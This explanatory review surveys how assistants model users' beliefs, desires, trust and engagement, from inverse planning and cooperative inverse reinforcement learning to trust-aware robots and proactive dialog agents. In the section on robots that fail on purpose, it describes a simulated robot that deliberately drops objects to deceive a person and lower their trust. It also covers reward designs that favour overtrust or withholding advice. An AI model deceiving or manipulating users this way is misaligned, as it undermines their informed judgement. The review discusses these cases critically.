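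In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and looks behind a building, where he finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though it never appears in the scene. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had preferred Lebanese to Korean, he would have stayed at the second.

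The model treats the student as an agent solving a POMDP and asks which beliefs and desires would make his walk sensible. For a single action *A*, the formula is

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\;\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\;\Pr(P\mid S)\;\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

The factors follow the order of events from right to left. The observer starts with probabilities for the student's initial beliefs *B*₀, his desires *D* and the situation *S* (where the trucks are and where he stands). The situation determines what he sees, *P*, which changes his beliefs from *B*₀ to *B*₁. His new beliefs and his desires then make some actions more likely than others, with β again allowing for errors. *B* stands for *B*₀ and *B*₁ together.

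In the case of Karim's half-read email, *S* includes the client's suggestion of Thursday, but *P* is only the preview, so *B*₁ does not yet include the meeting.

Sixteen participants watched animations of such walks. After each one they rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot at the start. Baker and colleagues compared their average ratings in 73 scenarios with the full model and three simpler ones:

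| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires. If the student knew which truck was behind the building, his walk there and back would make no sense, so the model had to treat the walk as an error. The cue-based model inferred beliefs nearly as well as the full model, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and was the worst at inferring desires.

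A second experiment reversed the task. Its 176 participants knew which food carts a person preferred and had to work out the carts' locations from the person's path. The full model reached 0.91, and the cue-based one 0.61. An assistant could use this kind of inference when its user has seen something it has not. If Karim takes a phone call and then deletes Thursday's appointment, the client has probably cancelled.

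All these correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match those of human observers. They do not show whether the inferences would be right about real minds, because the students were triangles on a screen and had no beliefs to check. Human observers can be wrong, as Lumière's experts were when they mistook users' curiosity about their advice for confirmation. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because these showed behaviour that no rational agent would produce. They suggest that the assumption of rationality may hold for walking to lunch but fail in areas where people plan badly, and that observers may overestimate people's rationality there.

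### A user who teaches

Unlike Baker's observers, an assistant watches in order to help. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome, from the behaviour of someone trying to maximise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward function and then adopt it. First, a robot that sees its owner want coffee every morning should bring the owner coffee, not want coffee itself. Second, an owner who makes coffee efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, teaches it little, so it never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

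Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the task as a game in which human and robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to help it.

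Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies for this game can be reduced to solving a POMDP in which θ is hidden. The robot can then base its actions on the current state and its belief about θ.

Their example shows why the human should sometimes make a slightly worse choice to show the robot what she wants. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her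 own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that only maximised the immediate reward. The teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that models the human as acting randomly learns nothing from watching, while one that models the human as perfect can't distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same perfect path.

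A user may therefore respond in a certain way to teach the assistant something. Karim might turn down a useful meeting proposal at nine o'clock to teach the assistant to leave his mornings alone. If the assistant assumes that he judges each proposal only on its merits, it will conclude that he doesn't want the meeting. The theory avoids such misunderstandings by assuming that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. It also assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants.

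### Dropping the hand-built agent

Inverse planning requires a researcher to specify how people plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this requirement by training a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of many different artificial agents. The training was meant to teach it what agents have in common and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

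ToMnet has three parts. A character net summarises what an agent did in past episodes, a mental state net summarises what it has done in the current one, and a prediction net combines the two summaries to predict what the agent will do next. This resembles Hui and Boutilier's split between lasting traits and passing states, except that ToMnet is not given a list of traits. Rabinowitz and colleagues call what the network has learned about agents as a whole its general theory of mind, which works as a prior probability. They call its summary of one agent the agent-specific theory of mind, which works as the updated probability.

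The agents moved through small grids with walls and coloured objects. In one test, most agents had a favourite object, but 20% of them were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have chosen it only because it was close. Accepting a convenient offer is ambiguous in the same way. If Ruth accepts an entry that takes one click, she may want it, or she may find refusing more trouble.

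The network also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. In the original, a child watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and has to say where the person thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to walk to another square before coming back for it. Sometimes the objects swapped places as the agent reached that square. ToMnet's input included every swap, but when one happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would still head for the old location, even when its training had included no swaps. However, it also predicted that unseen swaps would influence agents somewhat, when they actually had no immediate effect.

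Predicting what an agent will do is easier than stating what it believes. To make ToMnet report an agent's beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They acknowledge that people in the real world reveal far less. ToMnet also predicted agents less well when they differed from those it was trained on. An assistant that had learned from people like Ruth would have the same problem with Karim. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses ToMnet's three-part design to help artificial agents predict their teammates.

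### Opposite desires, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, however much of it they see. Behaviour depends on a person's desires and on how they pursue them, including any errors they make, and the observer has to infer both.

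In their notation, a reward function *R* represents the person's desires, a planner *p* turns desires into behaviour, and a policy π states what the person does in every situation. A planner and reward function together explain the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that satisfies this equation. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Any desire is therefore compatible with any behaviour, provided the observer may assume that the person makes suitable errors.

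Such a planner looks absurd, and the usual defence against absurd explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose Karim's whole policy is to refuse proposals in the morning and accept them in the afternoon. Three very short explanations fit it perfectly:

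- he wants nothing at all, and acts this way regardless;
- he values refusing in the morning and accepting in the afternoon for their own sake, and always does what he values;
- he hates doing exactly those things, and always does what he hates most.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation would be that the user wants useful entries, dislikes interruptions, and sometimes refuses things he would have liked. This explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which refusals are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim about length with evidence that human biases are complex, but leave it as a conjecture. It could be false if the shortest description of a person's behaviour already consisted of desires and a way of pursuing them.

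Another part of the argument does not depend on that conjecture. Take the sensible explanation, reverse every desire, and replace the planner with one that first reverses whatever desires it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same:

$$(-p)(-R) = p\bigl(-(-R)\bigr) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original, so a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to rule it out. Both predict every click equally well, so the assistant could use either if it only had to predict what Karim does. But if it acts on the reversed explanation, it will work against everything he wants.

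Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two desires are opposites, but each comes with a belief that makes the call reasonable.

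### Assumptions, questions and other situations

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. Inverse planning makes one such assumption, that people are roughly rational, which rules out a person who systematically chooses what he dislikes.

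A wrong assumption about people's errors can mislead an assistant, so some researchers have tried to learn those errors along with people's desires. In simulations, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this generally worked better than assuming that people act perfectly or make random errors. Assuming perfection worked better for some simulated people who made no random errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that a tiny mistake in modelling a person can cause a large mistake in the inferred desires, though only in contrived cases. In the paper's experiments, the inferred desires became steadily more accurate as the model came closer to people's actual behaviour, so an assistant's assumptions can be useful without being exactly right.

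An assistant can avoid some errors by asking the user. A person who misjudges how long tasks take will plan their day badly, but may still choose well between two finished schedules. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) suggests that when a bias is known not to affect one kind of feedback, a robot could ask for that kind. But answering is also behaviour, so the assistant still has to assume that the answer reflects what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

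Watching people in several situations helps most once the assistant has assumed how rational they are. Even perfectly rational people with different desires may act alike in one setting. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing experts in different environments, or experts who discount the future differently, determines their shared reward function up to a constant. Such observations do not rule out the reversed explanation, that people want the opposite and always choose what they want least, because it fits behaviour in every environment.

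### Distrust or a bad moment

An assistant can distinguish two common reasons for refusal, distrust and bad timing, by comparing a user's responses in different situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is equally likely to be one of two types. Type D distrusts the assistant and rejects 80% of its offers at any time. Type T minds only the timing, and rejects 80% of offers when busy but 10% during a break.

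The assistant makes an offer while the user is busy, and the user rejects it. Both types reject 80% of offers when busy, so the probability of T is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), still 50%. An acceptance would not help either, since both types accept the other 20%. After a thousand offers at busy moments, the assistant could predict the rejection rate almost perfectly and still not know which type the user is.

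Now it makes an offer during a break, and the user accepts. T does this 90% of the time and D 20%, so

$$P(T\mid\text{acceptance at a break})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}\approx 0.82.$$

A second acceptance at a break would raise the probability to about 95%. A rejection at the first break would instead have raised the probability of D from 50% to 89%. If the assistant sees only acceptances and rejections, it can distinguish distrust from a bad moment only by varying its timing.

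The calculation assumes that the offers are equally good at both times. If the assistant saves its best offers for breaks, D may accept them because they are better, which is one reason to choose the times at random. The calculation also assumes that the assistant can tell a break from a busy moment. Fogarty's office sensors missed more than half of the worst moments, and each busy moment that the assistant mistakes for a break makes T look more like D.

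Even if the assistant knew T for certain, it would not know which desire explains Karim's behaviour. He may want the proposals but be unable to deal with them while he is busy. Or he may never want them, but accept them during breaks because he is too tired to argue. Both explanations predict the same clicks at every hour, so the assistant cannot tell them apart by changing when it makes proposals. In the first case it should hold its proposals until he takes a break, and in the second it should stop making them. It could ask him which is true, preferably when he isn't tired.

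## Trust and engagement as hidden states, 2015–2026

A real user's distrust changes with experience, unlike that of the imaginary user who rejects 80% of the assistant's offers however good the earlier ones were. If the assistant has been right all week, Karim may start accepting its proposals, and if it keeps telling him what he already knows, he may stop reading them. Because the assistant's own actions cause these changes, it can plan for them as well as track them. From 2015 on, researchers built models for both purposes, at first mainly for robots.

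### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), an earlier review with the same main title as Hoff and Bashir's, describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on what it can do. People can trust a machine more or less than its abilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

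Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A match on average is not enough. In an invented example, Ruth's assistant gets the date right in 98% of emails that name a day and an hour, but in only 70% of those with phrases like "same time next week". The two kinds are equally common, and Ruth expects 84% accuracy on both, so her trust is right on average but too low for the first kind and too high for the second. It lacks what Lee and See call resolution, because she doesn't distinguish between the assistant's different levels of capability.

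Lee and See separate trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because switching it on takes too long, or because they are confident they can do the job themselves. A model that infers trust from behaviour therefore has to represent how trust and other causes combine to produce that behaviour.

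### A new estimate every three seconds

*OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) models a supervisor's trust in a robot as a hidden state. The robot follows a visible boundary in the terrain, such as a coastline, on its own, and the supervisor can take over at any time. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) gives the full model and updated results.

OPTIMo represents trust as a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a probability for each of 300 small ranges. It divides time into windows, typically of three seconds, and records five things in each:

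- how well the robot performed, judged by how often its own steering program failed;
- whether the supervisor took over;
- whether there was another reason to take over, such as a change of target;
- any report by the supervisor, at the press of a button, that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same;
- any trust rating from a questionnaire after a session.

The update has two steps. OPTIMo first predicts how trust will change from the robot's performance *p*, which is 1 when the robot works well and 0 when it fails. For one participant, the expected trust *t* in window *k* was

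$$t_k = t_{k-1} - 0.0089 + 0.0153\,p_k + 0.0029\,(p_k - p_{k-1}).$$

While the robot works well, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 per window. It falls by 0.0118 when the robot first fails and by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. Thirty seconds of failure therefore lower trust by about 0.092, and the robot then has to work well for about 42 seconds to restore it. Xu noticed the same tendency in many other participants.

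The second step uses Bayes' rule to adjust this prediction to what the supervisor did. If trust is steady and there is no outside reason to take over, the same participant takes over with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(131.2-157.1\,t)}}.$$

The probability that this person takes over is 99.6% at a trust of 0.80, but only 0.4% at 0.87, so OPTIMo can nearly rule out the lower value when they leave the controls alone. A sudden small drop in trust also makes taking over almost certain. A change of target has the same effect even at full trust, so taking over after one is no evidence of distrust. Without a similar input for Karim's deadlines, an assistant would count every refusal on a busy day as a loss of trust.

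Xu fitted a separate model for each of 21 participants on their first five sessions and tested it on the other five. The predicted trust ratings had a typical error of 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1 with three-second windows, and 0.12 with one window per session.

An older type of model, which predicts trust from performance and failures alone, had an error of 0.27 when Xu fitted it to each person separately, but 0.14 when Xu fitted it to all participants together. A personal model is therefore not always better than a pooled one, especially when it is fitted to only five ratings per person. OPTIMo was slightly more accurate than the pooled model over whole sessions and slightly less accurate with three-second windows. But the pooled model also required data on how often the boundary was out of the robot's view, which a robot usually cannot detect while working. OPTIMo's predictions correlated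 significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, though significance is hard to reach with five test ratings per person.

### Bottles first, glass last

OPTIMo estimates trust but does not choose what the robot should do. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, put trust into a POMDP, so that a robot could plan around it. The robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or takes over. The team earns points as follows:

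| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person believes that the robot will succeed with probability *b*, the value of letting it continue, *v*, is *b* times the points for success plus (1 − *b*) times the points for failure. The person lets the robot continue with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵛ). More trust raises *b*, which affects the decision most when failure loses the most points. If *b* increases from 0.6 to 0.9 for every object, *v* goes from −1.8 to 1.8 for the glass, and the chance that the person lets the robot continue rises from 14% to 86%. For a bottle, that chance rises only from 65% to 71%.

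Chen and colleagues studied how trust changes by showing 76 people online videos of the robot and asking them to rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, and stayed the same or fell slightly when the person took over. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data only a little better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4) and had more parameters, so this is weak evidence that the trust estimate improves predictions.

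The planning robot cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last. A second robot, which ignored trust, started with the glass because it was worth the most points. Among 201 people online, the planning robot's teams scored significantly more. People intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. When 20 people worked with a real robot, they never intervened for the can with the planning robot, and they intervened 71% less often for the glass.

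During these tests, the robot estimated trust from people's actions and never saw their ratings. The experiments did not include a third robot that always left the glass until last without estimating trust, so they show that the order matters but not whether inferring each person's trust helps.

### A robot that fails on purpose

In those experiments the robot never dropped anything, so it always deserved more trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, 2018), an extended version of the work, also simulates a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should take over.

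Chen also let the simulated robot fail deliberately and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The planned policy starts with the can, partly to test the person's trust. If the person takes over, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets the robot continue, it infers that trust is high, deliberately drops the bottles and then reaches for the glass, which the person will now probably take. Dropping all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot.

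This policy corrects overtrust by deceiving the person about the bottles. The robot has no better option because the model contains a single trust value for all objects and no action for speaking. A robot that could say "I often drop glasses" would lower trust only in its handling of glasses, where less trust is warranted. An assistant could likewise tell Ruth that it is unsure of a date, instead of making her doubt everything it does.

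The simulation also shows that maximising trust differs from maximising performance. A robot rewarded only for trust never drops a bottle on purpose. In 10,000 simulated runs by Chen and colleagues, the policy that planned for points scored higher than the one that planned for trust, even when the robot always succeeded.

### Four levels of initiative

Kraus and colleagues, at the universities of Ulm and Augsburg, moved from robots to an assistant that gives advice in conversation. They collected data from 308 people who played a game about managing a company. In each of 12 steps, such as hiring a manager or choosing a bank, players picked one of three to five options. The assistant knew the best option and could show four levels of initiative:

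- none, where it waits for the player to ask;
- notification, where it says that it has a suggestion and lets the player ask for it;
- suggestion, where it recommends an option directly;
- intervention, where it makes the decision and moves on.

After each step, players rated how much they trusted the assistant, from 1 to 5. The researchers used these data to train a program to estimate trust from 57 features of the player and the game. The program had an F1 score of 0.533, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.2. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases the program finds.

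In *Development of a Trust-Aware User Simulator for Statistical Proactive Dialog Modeling*, Kraus, Riekenbrauck and Minker (2023) also built a user simulator from the data. Each simulated player has an age, a gender, five personality traits, and levels of expertise, technical affinity and propensity to trust (a general readiness to trust machines). The trust estimate uses all of these, but only the last three influence how the player acts. The simulator reduces each of those three to high or low, which gives eight types. It draws the player's time, score and requests for help from the records of similar people at the same step and level of initiative.

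The 308 players supply 308 records for each step, an average of fewer than ten for each combination of the eight types and four levels of initiative. When a combination has fewer than ten, the simulator pools data from all types, so many of its "personal" reactions are probably those of an average player.

Kraus and colleagues compared simulated with real behaviour using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 0.172. Simulated requests for help were close to reality, at 0.031, while game scores were the least realistic, at 0.354. Both the simulator and the comparison used data from the same 308 people, so the results do not show how well the simulator would imitate anyone new.

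### Training for trust

In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) then trained an assistant on 25,000 games with simulated players. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The reward for each step was the sum of −20 to 20 points for estimated trust, 0 to 15 for the player's success, and 10 if the step took no longer than average.

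The researchers compared the trained assistant with five others over 500 simulated games each. Four never changed their level of initiative, and one followed hand-written rules based on trust and difficulty. Efficiency is success divided by time, and the combined score is efficiency multiplied by trust.

| Assistant | Efficiency | Trust (1–5) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.359 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
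| Hand-written rules | 0.318 | 3.14 | 1.05 |
| Always none | 0.292 | 3.18 | 0.96 |
| Always notification | 0.296 | 3.01 | 0.91 |
| Always suggestion | 0.302 | 2.97 | 0.92 |
| Always intervention | 0.389 | 2.46 | 0.97 |

Making every decision for the players was most efficient but earned the least trust. The trained assistant mixed the levels and kept most of the efficiency and trust. However, the trust figures come from the same imperfect estimator that supplied the reward, and Kraus and colleagues did not test the trained assistant on real people.

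The reward would also be risky outside this game. A step with the highest trust and below-average success earns 25 points before the bonus for speed, while one with medium trust and above-average success earns 15. The assistant in the game always knew the best option, so there was little risk of players trusting its advice too much. If the assistant made mistakes, the same reward would favour overtrust.

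### What redundant advice does to engagement

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model engagement, the probability θ that a user attends to advice and follows it, instead of including trust in the reward. In their example, a car warns of a collision every time the driver parks in their own garage, and the driver learns to ignore the warnings, even when the danger is real.

In the model, a user makes a series of decisions. Without help, the user is right with probability α_H in familiar situations and α_L in unfamiliar ones. After each decision, there is a fixed chance that the situation switches between familiar and unfamiliar. The assistant either gives advice, which is always correct, or stays silent. The user follows advice with probability θ, and a user who ignores it does as well as without it. The probability of a right decision with advice is therefore θ + (1 − θ)α, where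 α is α_H or α_L depending on the situation.

Engagement then changes at a rate η:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\theta(1-\eta) & \text{if there was advice and the user would have been right anyway,}\\ \theta+(1-\theta)\eta & \text{if the user would have been wrong without advice,}\\ \theta & \text{if there was no advice and the user was right.}\end{cases}$$

The middle line covers advice that prevents a mistake, a mistake made after ignoring advice, and a mistake made without any advice. All three show the user that advice is worth having.

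If η = 0.3 and a user starts fully engaged, three redundant pieces of advice cut engagement from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.343. The user then faces an unfamiliar case, which they would get right 30% of the time without advice. Advice would have guaranteed a right decision at full engagement, but at 0.343 the probability is 0.343 + 0.657 × 0.3, or about 54%.

This gives a new way to define *L*, the loss from an unwanted offer in Horvitz's rule. Horvitz had to enter a value for annoyance, but here the loss is the help that the user will later ignore. The first redundant piece of advice lowers the chance of a right decision in the next unfamiliar case from 100% to 79%, an expected loss of 0.21 right decisions in that case.

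The assistant cannot see engagement, but it sees the situation and whether each decision was right. If the user makes a mistake after receiving advice, they must have ignored it, because the advice is always correct. If the decision is right, the user may have followed the advice or reached the same answer without it. At an engagement of 0.5 in an unfamiliar case, where a user who ignores the advice is right 30% of the time, the probability that they followed it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%. The assistant keeps a probability for each of 20 levels of engagement and searches ahead for the action that should lead to the largest number of right decisions, counting later ones slightly less.

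### How much planning gains

Steyvers and Mayer illustrate the model with a run of 100 decisions in which familiarity switches every 20 steps. Users are always right in familiar cases and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The planned policy led to 91% right decisions, constant advice to 85% and no advice to 77%. In their wider simulations, the gap at the same standard settings was smaller, and it varied with the assumptions:

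| Setting | Planned | Always on | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (η = 0.3) | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes quickly (η = 0.5) | 86.4% | 84.9% | 65.1% |
| User right in 70% of unfamiliar cases | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| User right in 80% of familiar cases | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Familiarity switches half the time | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

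Planning helps most when engagement changes slowly, because a user who has stopped listening takes longer to start again. It doesn't help if users also make mistakes often in familiar cases, because the best policy is then to advise all the time.

Under most settings, the planned policy gave advice about half the time, and about half the cases were unfamiliar. A rule that advised only in unfamiliar cases, without estimating engagement, would give advice about as often. Steyvers and Mayer compared their policy only with constant advice and no advice, so the simulations do not show how much the estimate of engagement contributes.

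The model also rests on assumptions that no human data had tested. One is that following advice is harmless, though real advice is sometimes wrong and can then do harm. Another is that users can tell whether they would have been right without the advice. A third is that engagement recovers as easily as it falls, so that three mistakes raise it from 0.343 back to 0.77.

### When people can switch the advice off

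In *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (2025), Mayer and Steyvers then studied how people treat an irritating assistant. The 198 participants watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. Each had 40 trials at four levels of difficulty. Some received no help, some could request it, and others got pop-ups on every trial, on a random half or on the hardest half. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its help took several seconds to load.

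People were more likely to switch the assistant off after frequent recent pop-ups, and more likely to switch it back on when trials were difficult. The first result suggests that the number of interruptions drives people away, a factor the engagement model does not include. People also followed the advice too often on easier trials and too rarely on harder ones. The groups with an assistant made fewer correct judgements per minute than the group without one, although Mayer and Steyvers calculate that using the assistant optimally would have made them more productive.

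*Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports an experiment in which the assistant offered advice on every trial, on a random subset or on a "complementary" one. Participants could switch it off and on at any time. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead them to switch it off, and they were slow to switch it back on, even when it would clearly have helped. Mayer's conference abstract gives no figures, so the length of the delay is unknown. Still, any such delay is a problem for the 2025 model, in which a few mistakes soon restore engagement. Once Karim has switched his assistant off, it cannot re-engage him with a good proposal, so a redundant proposal may do more damage than the model predicts. Mayer has since developed a new POMDP that includes people's decisions to switch advice off and on.

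### Silence affects people differently

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people stay receptive to an assistant's advice when it withholds some. In a preregistered experiment, 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they chose an option, saw any advice the assistant gave and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The assistant told the other group that it would advise only when it judged this useful, then gave no advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to sixth. All the advice was sound, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

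Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of those who had experienced the earlier silences accepted it, compared with 38.2% of those who had received constant advice. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68.1% after silences and 73.4% after constant advice, which was not a statistically significant difference. The effect of the silences differed significantly between the two kinds of participant.

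The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time at first and 41.4% later. Among those whose assistant was sometimes silent, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This fits the idea that unneeded advice wears down engagement, but the analysis was exploratory and covered only 182 answers. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Experts reported less effort when the assistant was sometimes silent, but in the statistical analysis this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the rise in acceptance.

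Participants' beliefs about their own skill, not their actual accuracy, predicted how they responded to silence. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, by contrast, advice lowers engagement when the user would have been right without it. So Karim may find an assistant's advice redundant even when he is about to make a mistake. Ruth, who relies on her assistant, may take its silence as a loss of support, whereas in the model silence never lowers engagement. A single update rule for all users would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

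### Whose interest engagement serves

An assistant that plans how to keep its user listening may seem to serve itself or the company that sells it, because it treats the user's attention as something to manage. A company could use the same methods to make people dependent on its product.

Steyvers and Mayer's model addresses this by rewarding the assistant only for the user's right decisions, so engagement has value only if it helps the user later. Under the update rule, engagement rises by the same amount with or without advice when the user would have been wrong alone, but advice lowers engagement when the user would have been right. An assistant rewarded for engagement would therefore never give advice and would let the user make every mistake. The planned policy instead gives advice in unfamiliar cases, even though this may lower engagement. Steyvers and Mayer compare this restraint to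 the off-switch problem, which is how to design a machine that lets people turn it off.

The reply does not apply to every system that models trust. Kraus and colleagues trained an assistant that earned up to 20 points per step for trust itself, and training on user approval raises a similar problem. A system with a good reward may also use unacceptable methods, as when the robot drops bottles on purpose.

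Even the planned policy sometimes allows a worse decision in one case to improve decisions in others. When Steyvers and Mayer assumed that users were right in 90% of familiar cases, the policy still gave advice only half the time. It raised overall accuracy from 80.6% with constant advice to 82.5%, but users made some mistakes in familiar cases that advice could have prevented. The reward counts all mistakes equally. Karim might accept a missed reminder about an internal meeting in return for fewer interruptions, but not a missed meeting with his most important client. The assistant would have to know that before it decided to stay silent.

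## User models built by language models, 2023–2026

Lumière, OPTIMo and the other early systems used clicks, pauses and ratings to estimate a few quantities researchers had chosen in advance, such as frustration or trust. They couldn't understand Karim's correspondence, so they couldn't tell which client matters most to him. A language model can read his emails and note in plain words that he answers this client within minutes and lets the others wait. The user model can then be a page of text, with no fixed list of user types. But the language model has to understand people well enough to write that page, and it has to act on it.

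### Stating a belief and using it

The first dispute was about false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions and found that the best models solved most of them. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023). When the container in the story was transparent, for instance, the model still expected the character to be mistaken about its contents, even though the character could see them. Ullman's result suggested that the models in this dispute, all now obsolete, had learned what such stories usually look like.

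*SimpleToM*, a test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, showed that models could correctly identify what someone believes and still wrongly predict what that person will do. The prediction matters more for an assistant. For example, a model might correctly state that Karim hasn't seen the email moving Thursday's meeting to four o'clock, then predict that he will turn up at four.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

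Users' requests can also rest on false beliefs. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment that can't access it. If the assistant does as asked, the error remains.

In an exploratory look at real conversations with coding agents, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of these cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

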